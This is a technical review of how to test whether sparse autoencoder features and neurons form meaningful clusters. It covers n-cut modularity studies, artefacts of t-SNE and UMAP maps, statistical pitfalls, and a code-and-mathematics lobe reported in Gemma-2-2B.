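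Matching features by frequency can make two groups more comparable, but stricter matching excludes more features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) pairs each feature in one group with the feature in the other that is closest to it in frequency rank. Before matching, the groups' average frequencies differed by 0.72 standard deviations. Allowing paired features to differ by up to 20 percentile points reduced this to 0.17 and kept 86% of the first group. A limit of 5 points reduced it to 0.03 but kept only 55%, and the result applied only to the features that were kept. The matched features could still differ in other ways, such as whether they responded to grammar or to meaning.

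The covariance null tests claims that clusters exist. A long, thin cloud of points can be divided into groups that are far apart on average, even if the cloud has no gaps. Comparing the cloud with random points that have the same covariance, meaning they match its spread in each direction, shows whether the real points clump more than their overall spread would produce. Li and colleagues made such a comparison after reducing the features to their 100 main directions, and found the most clumping in the middle layers. The comparison does not test whether the clumps correspond to topics.

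### Circular tests and selected results

A test is circular if its method guarantees some of the agreement between relatedness and distance that the test is meant to detect. This is obvious when both come from the same measure, but harder to spot in other cases.

SAE features are a borderline case. Whether a feature is active depends on how far the activation vector points along the direction the SAE uses to detect it, which is usually similar to the feature's own direction. Two features with similar directions may therefore be active on the same tokens for geometric reasons alone. Training for sparsity counteracts this by discouraging the SAE from using two nearly identical features at once. Counting over blocks of 256 tokens also reduces the problem, because related features no longer have to be active on the same token.

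Sometimes no fair control exists. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) selects features whose directions align with a particular token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents that token. This alignment alone might explain any effect of removing the features, so the study looked for other features with the same alignment, to within 0.02 in cosine, but found hardly any. The closest controls typically differed by 0.18 in one family of sparse autoencoders and by 0.51 in another, because nearly all features with such strong alignment were single-token features. Comparing the features with these controls therefore can't separate the effect of alignment from the effect of being a single-token feature.

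Choosing what to report after seeing the results is a related problem. If a researcher tests 30 layers for locality and none has any, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 79%, assuming the tests are independent. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the selection on the shuffled data. If they report the best score over all layers, they also take the best score over all layers from each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each shuffle to every layer of a model at once, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers.

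The correction can overturn a finding. Earlier studies reported that the larger networks are, the more similarly they represent the same inputs. Gröger and colleagues point out that larger networks have more layers in which to find a good match, and that many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when the networks are unrelated. After they corrected for both, the trend largely disappeared for scores based on overall structure. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained significant, which is a reason to prefer neighbour statistics when there are many dimensions.

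### Small p-values and weak effects

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the effect. With eight features, even perfect separation gives p = 0.029. With 10,000 features, half on each of two topics, nearest neighbours would share a topic 50% of the time by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points across random shuffles of the labels. Agreement of 53% would therefore be at least four standard deviations above chance, with a p-value below 0.0001. But 47% of the features would still have a nearest neighbour on the other topic, and the topics would not look like separate regions.

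Correlations need the same care, because a dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, so almost any correlation will be significant. In features from DINO, a family of vision models, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found a correlation of 0.28 between how much two features are active together and how similar their directions are. Co-activation therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in similarity (0.28 squared), and would be a poor guide to where any given feature is.

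### Groups of strongly connected neurons

In 2020 and 2021, researchers ran tests of this kind on image classifiers, using connection weights to measure distance. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that joins them. It then groups the neurons by spectral clustering. This method uses a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each neuron coordinates, so that strongly connected neurons tend to be close, and then clusters the coordinates.

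The score for a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{total weight of links that leave } X_i}{\text{total weight of links at the neurons in } X_i}$$

Links inside a group count twice in the denominator, once for each end. A lower score means the groups are more separate. Dividing the score by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link weight that leads outside it.

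Spectral clustering looks for divisions with a low n-cut, so it will find a fairly low one even in a random network. A fair test therefore compares the trained network with shuffled networks clustered in the same way. The 2020 study trained simple networks with four hidden layers on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Half of the networks had dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The study then pruned the networks, setting 90% of the weights to zero. It made 320 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer, and divided every network into four groups.

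| Images | Dropout | N-cut | N-cut, shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of these networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, but the differences are only 2% to 14%. Five of the ten photograph networks without dropout had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. An n-cut of 2.00 with four groups means that half of a typical group's link weight leads outside it. The study describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

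*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more kinds of network, dividing each into 12 groups and comparing it with 50 or 100 shuffles. The results depended heavily on architecture and training. Simple networks trained on images of digits or clothing, with dropout or with no regularisation, had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles in every run. None of the 40 small convolutional networks did after pruning. All six large networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, had lower n-cuts than nearly all their shuffles.

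Two of the ImageNet networks show why the size of the effect has to be reported separately from its statistical significance. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318, compared with an average of 6.375 for its shuffles. This is only 0.9% lower, but it is dozens of standard deviations below the average because the shuffles varied so little. ResNet-18's n-cut was 7% below its shuffles' average, but only about two standard deviations below it. Both networks have a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

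As a stricter control, Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but all ten networks trained without dropout on a set small enough to memorise were more clusterable than theirs. This suggests that the grouping comes from learning something and not from the training procedure alone. In another control, they shuffled only the weights that survived pruning, which preserves which neurons are connected. These shuffles had lower n-cuts than ordinary ones, so part of the effect comes from which connections survive. In the examples they show, however, the trained networks' n-cuts were lower still.

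One test of whether the groups reflect separate jobs used networks trained on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version the two digits were always the same, and in the other they were chosen independently and the network had to add them, so it could process each half separately first. After pruning, the n-cut was 8% below the shuffled average for the addition task and 1% below for the matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the figures were 4.5% and 4%, so the evidence that the groups reflect separate jobs is weak.

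Another weakness is that these n-cuts are computed from raw weights. Because of the ReLU rescaling symmetry described earlier, some of the measured grouping could depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Do connected neurons do related work?

A low n-cut shows that groups of strongly connected neurons exist, but not that the neurons in each group do related work. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether they do. They divided each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer, which rules out depth and group size as explanations. When they grouped neurons by correlations between activations instead of by weights, they avoided circularity by measuring the effects of ablation on images that had not been used to form the groups.

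They measured whether each group of neurons was important and whether it was coherent. A group is important if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing a random set of neurons does. It is coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing, which they measured in several ways. For example, they generated an image that activates the whole group as strongly as possible and recorded how strong the activation was. They also checked whether removing the group lowers accuracy much more on some classes of image than on others.

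Important groups were more common than chance predicts, but the typical group was often unremarkable. In VGG networks (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped by weights across the whole network, more groups were highly damaging than expected. Yet the average effect score was 0.68, where 1 means the same as a random set, which corresponds to about half the damage of a random set. A few groups mattered a great deal and most mattered little, so reporting only the p-value or only the average would have been misleading.

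In the tests of coherence, a single image could usually activate a connected group more strongly than a random set. But removing a group rarely harmed particular classes more than removing a random set did, and often the harm was spread more evenly across classes. The neurons in a group seem to detect related visual patterns, but there is little sign that they belong to one class of object. Grouping by weights gave similar results to grouping by activations, and it requires no data.

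### What has followed

Later studies have also looked for groups in the weights of small networks and asked what produces them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) adds noise that grows with a neuron's activity and reports that modular connections emerge. It identifies groups from the same kind of eigenvectors as the earlier work, then sorts the neurons by group before plotting the weights, so the sorting determines where the blocks appear in its plots.

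*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for the connections within a recurrent layer, which feeds its output back into itself. Its score compares the weight inside each group of neurons with the weight expected if each neuron kept its total incoming and outgoing weight but had no preference for its own group. This prevents a few neurons with very strong connections from being mistaken for a module. The score treats positive and negative weights separately, whereas the earlier studies ignored the sign. The study tries between 2 and 10 groups and keeps the division with the highest score. Because of this selection, even a random network could get a positive score, so comparisons between networks are more informative than the score alone.

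*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites the work of Hod and colleagues as a precedent, but it measures overlap without using the connections between neurons. It therefore does not test whether the neurons for a given task are also strongly connected to each other.

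## Checking whether a two-dimensional map shows real clusters

Many claims about regions in a language model rest on two-dimensional maps of thousands of SAE features. Each feature is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a program places it as a dot on the map. The dots often form clusters, and published maps of SAE dictionaries show features with related meanings close together. A cluster on the map can reflect a real group, but it can also be a projection artefact, a pattern that appears on the map but is absent from the data.

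### Why a flat map loses neighbours

In a space with 20 or more dimensions, one feature can have 20 near neighbours that are not near each other. If the central feature is at the origin and each neighbour is one unit along a different axis, every neighbour is 1 unit from the centre and 1.41 units from every other neighbour. On a flat sheet, at most five points can all be closer to a central point than to each other, because they have to be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre. A flat map of these 21 features therefore has to move some neighbours away from the centre or put features close together that are not near each other.

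*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves a general result about how many dimensions a map needs to keep neighbours close and other pairs further apart. It treats a dataset as a graph with links between neighbours. For nearly all graphs with $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows with $\log n$, even if the map may partly mix up the two kinds of pair. The number typically grows for graphs with clear clusters too. For a map in Euclidean space that separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, the paper cites an older result that nearly all graphs need at least $n/15$ dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 points.

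These theorems describe typical graphs, in which about half of all pairs of points are neighbours. Real features have far fewer neighbours, arranged in a more orderly way, so the theorems don't show how much a particular map has lost.

### How t-SNE works

The two most common mapping programs are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE, which begins by turning distances into probabilities:

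$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

This is the probability of picking point $x_j$ as a neighbour of $x_i$. It falls with the distance between them along a bell curve, and $\sigma_i$ sets the curve's width. If there are only two other points, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2 = 3$, the curve's values are 0.72 and 0.26. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

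The researcher sets the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities in bits. Ten equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 10, while two neighbours with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 give 1.8. The program finds the width for each point that produces the chosen perplexity, so points in crowded areas get narrower curves than isolated points. It then averages $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points to get a single value $P_{ij}$ for each pair.

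Next, the program computes a second set of probabilities from the positions $y_i$ on the map:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The curve $1/(1+d^2)$ falls more slowly than the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$, reaching one-hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 10 rather than 2.1. Moderately dissimilar points therefore end up much further apart on the map. This makes up for the shortage of room in the plane but also widens the gaps between groups.

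Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets:

$$\text{mismatch} = \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This sum treats the two errors very differently. A pair with $P = 0.01$ and $Q = 0.001$, which should be close but is far apart, adds 0.023. The opposite error, with $P = 0.001$ and $Q = 0.01$, subtracts 0.002. It is penalised only because the $Q$ values add up to 1, so a high value for one pair leaves less for the others. The program stops at an arrangement that small moves can't improve, which may not be the best one.

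### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, define the weight of each link as

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The program picks $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. With $k = 3$, neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and so do neighbours at distances of 101, 102 and 103. The two points in a pair may assign different weights, $a$ and $b$, which the program combines as $a + b - ab$.

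UMAP draws the map by pulling linked points together and pushing each point away from others chosen at random. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP has a separate term in its loss function that directly penalises placing unrelated points together.

The main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between dots. McInnes and colleagues call the minimum distance "an essentially aesthetic parameter", so how tightly packed a group of dots looks depends partly on the user's visual preference.

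### Why t-SNE can't show how separate two groups are

Bergam and colleagues prove that two datasets can give identical t-SNE maps even if one has well-separated groups and the other has almost none. Their argument starts by adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance. Each term in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ then gains the same factor:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

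The extra factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same for any given width, so the chosen perplexity leads to the same widths as before. The rest of the procedure uses only these probabilities, so any map that t-SNE could produce from the old data could also come from the new data.

A set of points with the new distances always exists. If each point is given an extra dimension of its own and moved $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it, the squared distance between any two points rises by $C/2 + C/2 = C$.

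The silhouette score measures how separate groups are. For each point, it takes the average distance to points in the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to the other points in its own group, and divides by the larger of the two averages. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and 0 means no separation. For example, if a dataset has two equal groups, with points 1 unit apart within a group and 2 units apart across groups, the score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

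| | Original data | After adding 1,000 to squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 1,004 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between groups | 2 | 31.69 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

The points in the second dataset are almost equidistant, yet both datasets give the same picture. Bergam and colleagues call such a dataset an impostor, and show how to make one from any data by shrinking the squared distances between points and adding 1 to each. They did this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. The t-SNE maps of the real and impostor data were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were much less separated.

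However, an impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours as in the original data. The map may therefore group the points correctly without showing how far apart the groups are. In the table's example, each point's nearest neighbours all come from its own group in both datasets.

Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Because t-SNE ignores such a constant, it can sometimes recover groups that the noise has almost hidden. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two bell-shaped clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the points became closer to equidistant, but the map hardly changed.

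The same sensitivity to small differences makes maps unstable when points are nearly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced very different t-SNE maps by changing the squared distances by at most about 1%. UMAP was also extremely unstable on these datasets. SAE features may also be nearly equidistant. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ have a squared distance of $2 - 2c$, and random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. If unrelated features point in roughly random directions, most of their squared distances will be between 1.96 and 2.04.

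UMAP's map of the blood-cell impostor also showed much the same clusters as its map of the real data, but in different positions. Adding a constant to all the squared distances has no effect on t-SNE but can change UMAP's result, because UMAP's formula cancels out a constant added to the unsquared distances instead.

### How one extra point can hide the clusters

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE map showed two clear clusters. They then added one "poison point" at the average position of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. A map made with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which it varies most, barely changed.

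The extra point has this effect because, in high dimensions, the squared distance between two random points from the same cloud is about twice the squared distance from either one to the cloud's centre. A point in the middle is therefore a hub, meaning the nearest neighbour of most other points. It takes up a large share of their neighbour probabilities, which leaves less to hold each cluster together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

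The effect was milder in a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into 1,024-dimensional vectors. Adding 220 poison points could halve the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map, whereas 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single poison point, but several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably. A missing cluster on a map is therefore weak evidence that the group doesn't exist.

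### Common artefacts

**UMAP can split a continuum into separate clusters.** McInnes and colleagues point out that UMAP with a small number of neighbours tends to break a continuous shape into many disconnected pieces. Clustering the output can then make gradual change look like distinct categories. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, although their points were inputs to the network rather than units. They looked for clusters in the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. When they clustered the activations without UMAP and adjusted the settings to leave out as few points as possible, nearly everything fell into one large cluster, within which the activations varied gradually with the signal-to-noise ratio. Applying UMAP first generally produced more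 clusters, but the results varied so erratically between layers and settings that they abandoned this step.

t-SNE and UMAP adjust their scale around each point, so a tight group and a loose group can look similar in size on the map. Gaps are also unreliable. Bergam and colleagues prove that on a t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between a single outlier and all the other points can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however far away the outlier is in the original data. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP also hides outliers, and is more likely than t-SNE to place them deep inside a cluster.

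McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no clusters. When UMAP was set to use few neighbours for each point, the maps showed structure that came only from chance in the sampling. McInnes and colleagues compare this to seeing constellations among the stars, and advise particular care with small, noisy datasets.

**Islands of duplicated features.** Some islands contain features that really are close together, but only because of how a researcher trained the SAE. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) replaced one large SAE with several smaller ones and a router that sends each activation vector to one of them. The smaller SAEs, which they call experts, are parts of the analysis tool, not of the language model. Since only one expert handles each vector, several experts have to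 learn their own copies of any feature that is useful for many inputs.

Mudide and colleagues used t-SNE to map about 65,000 features from eight such experts, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. One map showed the encoder directions, which the SAE uses to detect features, and the other showed the decoder directions, which are the features' own directions. The encoder directions formed a large cluster for each expert, surrounded by isolated dots. Each dot was a tight group of copies of one feature from different experts. The decoder map was more diffuse and had no such clear clusters. The number of experts was a setting of the SAE, but someone who saw only the encoder map might conclude that GPT-2 has eight regions.

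### Repeating the test in the original space

The most important check is to repeat the locality test on the original vectors instead of the map. If the map shows a cluster of mathematics features, the researcher can measure how often a feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity share its label, and compare the result with shuffled labels. The labels have to come from the features' functions, because the test is circular if the features were grouped by their position on the map.

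Nearest neighbours alone can't show whether a group is separate, because an impostor dataset has the same neighbours as the original. Showing that regions are separate also requires a measure that uses the sizes of the distances, such as the silhouette score. In the two-group example, this score falls from 0.5 to 0.0015 while the agreement between neighbours stays at 100%.

To check for duplicates, Mudide and colleagues counted the features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They found none in ordinary SAEs of the type they compared, but 5% to 10% of features in the versions with experts exceeded this threshold.

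Researchers can also draw a graph directly from the original distances. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, do this with a method called ball mapper. It covers the features with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, features for everyday concepts formed two large clusters on the UMAP maps, but the graph showed many smaller ones. The graph also depends on settings such as the radius of the balls, and simplifying a graph can create other artefacts. Where the map and the graph disagree, researchers need to check the original distances.

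### Counting surviving neighbours

Yan and colleagues also found a pair of features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map. To find out how common such errors are, a researcher can compare each feature's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space and on the map, using the shared-neighbour measure described earlier.

Suppose a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are A to J, and its ten nearest on the map are B, E, H and seven others. Three of the original ten remain, so neighbour survival is 30%. With 10,001 features, that is 300 times the chance level, but a reader who assumes that nearby dots are neighbours in the original space would still be wrong seven times out of ten.

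Averaging over all features can hide differences between parts of the map, so it helps to calculate survival for each island too. The size of the errors also matters. If the seven lost neighbours rank 11th to 17th on the map, the picture is still roughly right, but if they are on another island, it is misleading. Two standard measures account for this: trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours more the further away they were originally, and continuity, which penalises lost neighbours more the further away they end up. All these measures depend on $k$, so results for several values of $k$ are more informative than for one.

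### Changing the seed, the settings and the data

Both programs can give a different map on each run, so the next step is to repeat the mapping with several random seeds and a range of perplexities or numbers of neighbours. A cluster of points that appears with only one setting is weak evidence of a real group.

Comparing maps by eye is difficult because one may be a rotated version of another. McInnes and colleagues use the Procrustes distance, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures how far apart the matching points remain. On a dataset of one million cells, UMAP's maps of random samples were much closer to its map of the full dataset than t-SNE's were to its own. UMAP was therefore more stable, but this doesn't show that its clusters were more accurate. A stable cluster on a map can still be an artefact, since an impostor dataset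 can produce the same t-SNE maps as the original at every perplexity.

Mapping random data shows what the program produces when there are no groups. For SAE features, the covariance null described earlier is suitable, with the random vectors rescaled to the features' length. The random vectors have to go through the same procedure as the features, including any initial PCA and any choice of the clearest map from several runs.

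Comparing the real map with the random ones is less subjective if it uses a score, such as the silhouette score of the clusters that a clustering program finds in each map. Near-duplicate features should be removed first, because they would make the real map look more clustered than the random ones even if the remaining features formed no groups.

### Precision and recall before drawing the map

If a map doesn't show an expected group, the cause may be the neighbour relations that the program calculated or the way it drew them. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) distinguish these causes by testing the neighbour relations before the program draws the map. Their method needs a label for each point, such as a feature's subject.

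A feature's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to features with the same label. Its recall is the share of all other features with that label that it links to. Suppose a mathematics feature links to six other mathematics features with a weight of 0.9 each and to four code features with a weight of 0.1 each. Its precision is 5.4/5.8, or 93%. If there are 100 other mathematics features, its recall is 6%.

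If precision is low, the links already mix the two subjects, so a faithful map will mix them too. If precision is high but the subjects are mixed on the map, the drawing step probably mixed them. Recall can be low even when a subject forms a connected group. A mathematics feature with ten links and 100 other mathematics features to find can't exceed 10% recall, yet chains of links may still connect the group. Allowing more neighbours tends to raise recall and lower precision, so neither measure is enough by itself. Precision should also be compared with what random links would give, which for a mathematics feature is about 20% if 20% of all features are about mathematics.

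This check can't detect the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. An impostor dataset has exactly the same t-SNE neighbour probabilities as the original, and therefore the same precision and recall, so only the original distances can distinguish the two.

### What a map is still good for

Researchers disagree about whether these maps belong in science. Some critics have compared them to reading tea leaves, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review whose 21 authors include one of UMAP's inventors. The review defends using maps to explore data and find hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. It cites maps that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples.

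Readers can use a map of SAE features to choose which groups to compare, find duplicates and navigate a large dictionary. De Bodt and colleagues point out that people criticise clustering less than maps, although it also requires subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more, because it reduces each point's position to membership of a group. A list of clusters therefore needs these checks too.

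## Whether features with related meanings point in similar directions

Measuring the angles between the original feature directions avoids the distortions of a flat map. By this measure, features with related meanings often point in similar directions, at least in the dictionaries researchers have examined. It is harder to say how strong the pattern is, and whether it comes from the model, the text or the sparse autoencoder.

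### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues picked a few features of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked at which others had the most similar directions. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Groups of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines surrounded a feature for immunology. Features for legal and social immunity were well apart from these medical ones. The groups around a feature for "inner conflict" had no clean boundaries, though features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing principles and far from those for emotional struggle.

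These are selected examples without a baseline. A reader can see why a Yosemite feature is near a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but might also find a link between many random pairs. A fairer test would mix real neighbours with random features and ask people to tell them apart.

A feature's nearest neighbours also depend on the size of the dictionary. The SAE with 1 million features had one for San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million had two, and the SAE with 34 million had eleven, each more specific than the original and close to it in direction. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can raise the score on a nearest-neighbour test without any change in the model, because the nearest neighbour of the only San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary has to be about something else, while each San Francisco feature in the largest has ten others about the same city. Comparisons between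 models therefore need dictionaries of similar size.

The number of features in a neighbourhood may also depend partly on how much text there is about its subject. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency exceeds roughly one divided by the number of active features. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million active features, the threshold was a little below one in 12 million. Topics that people often write about will have many subtopics above the threshold, so they are likely to have many features.

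### The code and mathematics lobe

Li and colleagues tested the pattern across a whole dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. About 41 features were active on an average token, and the researchers counted a feature only if its activation was above 1. They took at most four 256-token blocks from each of 50,000 documents, so the co-activation counts come from at most 200,000 blocks.

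They used spectral clustering to group the features twice. The first grouping used only the co-occurrence scores described earlier, and they call the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. The second used the cosine similarities between feature directions. If features that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions, the two groupings should agree.

When they asked for two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they asked for three, the prose lobe mainly split into one for chat and parliamentary debate and one for long scientific papers. They named the lobes by running 10,000 documents through the model and recording which lobe had the highest share of its features active in each block. All five ways of scoring co-occurrence produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

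Li and colleagues measured agreement with adjusted mutual information and with a classifier. They trained the classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each lobe, so the classifier can't score well by always guessing the largest lobe. The phi coefficient gave the best results by both measures, 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance.

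They also compared features without clustering them. For each feature, they found its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed the phi coefficient for each pair. Neighbours had higher phi coefficients than random pairs. The difference was clear in layer 12 and smaller in layer 0.

### How strong the agreement has to be

Even modest agreement between the two groupings could produce a figure of 954 standard deviations above chance. Suppose both groupings divide 16,000 features into two equal halves. Across random shuffles, the adjusted mutual information then has a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so a value of 0.06 is more than 900 standard deviations above chance. At that value, 64% of the features would fall in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. The real agreement may have been much stronger, but the number of standard deviations doesn't show whether it was.

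A classifier can also be highly accurate when clustering is very weak. Suppose every code feature has a component of 0.2 along one shared direction in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and is otherwise random. Two code features then have an average cosine of 0.04, or an angle of 88 degrees, so they are hardly closer together than unrelated features. But other features typically have components of only about 0.02 along the shared direction, so a classifier that finds this direction can identify nearly all the code features. The average cosine within and between lobes would measure more directly how compact the lobes are.

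The conclusion also depends on the number of lobes, which the researcher chooses. With only two, spectral clustering has to group mathematics with either code or prose. The result shows that mathematics features are active alongside code features more than alongside prose features. It doesn't show that mathematics and code form a single unit, because a finer division might separate them.

Li and colleagues' two null models do not rule out firing frequency or shared vocabulary as explanations. Code and mathematics share a lot of notation, so a stricter control would keep each feature's typical tokens.

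### Shared vocabulary

Brackets, equals signs, digits and single-letter names appear in both code and mathematics, so a feature that detects an opening bracket will be active in both, however the model then uses the bracket. If the lobe consists mostly of such features, it is a region for notation more than for mathematical reasoning.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments shows how much surface form can affect geometry. They looked for parallelograms, such as the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" might form if the step from male to female were the same in both pairs. At first they found mostly noise. In layer 0, the main direction in which pairs of words differed reflected word length. When they projected out irrelevant directions like this one, the groups of pairs with the same relation became much tighter. However, their method chooses the projection that best separates the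 known groups, which guarantees some of this improvement.

The comparison between layers is some evidence that shared tokens don't fully explain the link between direction and co-activation. Many features in early layers correspond to single tokens, so if shared tokens were the whole cause, the link should be at least as strong in layer 0 as in layer 12, but it was weaker in layer 0. Later layers seem to strengthen the link, perhaps by mixing information about the surrounding text into each token's representation.

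Two simple tests would help settle this. A researcher could repeat the analysis without features that respond to only a few different tokens. They could also run the model on mathematics written in ordinary words, such as "the sum of two odd numbers is even", and check whether the active features still belong to the lobe.

### Whether the autoencoder creates the pattern

An SAE will produce a dictionary from any set of activations, even those of an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had another language model write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored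 about as well as those from the trained models.

In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies they mostly continued to respond to one or a few. A random network still gives each token a consistent representation, which is enough to produce readable features for single tokens.

Heap and colleagues did not measure angles between features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) comes closer by comparing the features of the smallest Pythia model with those of a randomised copy. It finds only a small similarity between the two feature spaces, and attributes that similarity to simple properties of the text. This suggests that most of the relations between features depend on what the model has learned. But the randomised copy could still have clusters that differ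 from those in the trained model. Repeating the lobe analysis on an SAE trained on a randomised Gemma would check this directly.

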